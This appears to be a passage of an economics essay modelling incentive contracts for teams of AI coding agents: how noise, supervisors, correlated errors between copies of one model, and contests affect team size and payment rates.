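A company that keeps all ten agents has to cut their incentive rate sharply. It does better to halve the team and keep the rate unchanged. Ray proves that the rate stays exactly constant only if the noise varies as a power of the team size. If the noise varies with team size in some other way, changing the team size still makes the rate less sensitive to noise.

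Ray then adds a supervisor, possibly another AI agent, that can spend resources to make the measurement more accurate. The company can't see how much the supervisor spends, so it pays the supervisor a rate for each measured unit of output too. The supervisor dislikes risk, so it reduces the noise to steady its own income, which also steadies everyone else's. A better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile, and the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. In the case above, hiring a supervisor is worthwhile only if it makes the best team more than twice as large.

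This is a theory without data, and two of its assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. The first is that agents dislike risk. Ray suggests that a run of low payments could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down, but an operator with thousands of jobs faces little risk of this. As *r* approaches zero, the best team size in the model grows without limit. The second is that the company can charge agents fees, which limited liability forbids. With five agents at a rate of 0.5, the company promises bonuses totalling 2.5 times the value of the output and recovers the money by charging each agent a fee of 80 per cent of its expected bonus. If the company can't charge such fees, free riding again limits the size of the team.

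### When the candidates are copies of one model

The team of two in the earlier example was worth hiring because its members failed on different occasions. Two copies of one model probably fail on many of the same bugs. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their successes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The second copy adds 0.25(1 − *ρ*) to the chance of success. As *ρ* rises, each copy contributes less and so needs a larger share. The company does better with one copy than with two when *ρ* is above about 0.12.

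That limit applies to copies run by separate operators. A single operator that runs both has no one to free-ride on. At a share of 0.16, the second copy earns the operator 0.04 and costs it 0.04, so a single share of 0.16 is enough to get both copies to work. Two separate operators would each need 0.16, or 0.32 in total. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the company keeps 0.63 with one operator instead of 0.51 with two.

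| Who runs the two copies | Highest correlation at which the second is worth having |
|---|---|
| Two operators, effort hidden | 0.12 |
| One operator, effort hidden | 0.43 |
| The company itself, at cost | 0.84 |

Correlations above 0.12 arise easily. Suppose half of all bugs are easy and half are hard, agents fix 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, and nobody can tell in advance which are which. Even if two agents succeed or fail independently on any given bug, their successes across all the bugs have a correlation of 0.36. This would be true of two unrelated models that find the same bugs hard. Copies of one model would also share its particular blind spots.

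A screening test for a team should therefore record which bugs each candidate fixes as well as how many. For an agent that succeeds 50 per cent of the time, an unrelated agent that succeeds independently but only 40 per cent of the time is a slightly better partner than a copy whose results have a correlation of 0.12 with the original's. The test would need about 300 old bugs to distinguish a correlation of 0.12 reliably from zero.

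Ray doesn't model where the noise comes from, but the formula can be extended to show how correlated errors limit the size of the team. If every agent adds its own noise of variance *σ*² and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the best team size is 1/√(*ρrcσ*²). When *rcσ*² is 0.04, the best team has ten agents if the correlation is 0.25, or five if the agents are copies with identical errors. With independent errors there would be no limit. The correlation between real agents' errors has yet to be measured.

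Copies make evenly matched rivals in a contest. If luck affects both copies equally, the one with more effort behind it wins, as in the all-pay auction. Two rival operators that each value the prize at 20 would together spend 20 on effort on average, compared with 3.125 when the values were 20 and 5. The larger of their two efforts would average 13.3. Much of their combined effort would be wasted, though, because the losing patch would probably resemble the winning one. The contest also works only if the operators are rivals, since one that secretly entered both copies would win the prize without making any effort.
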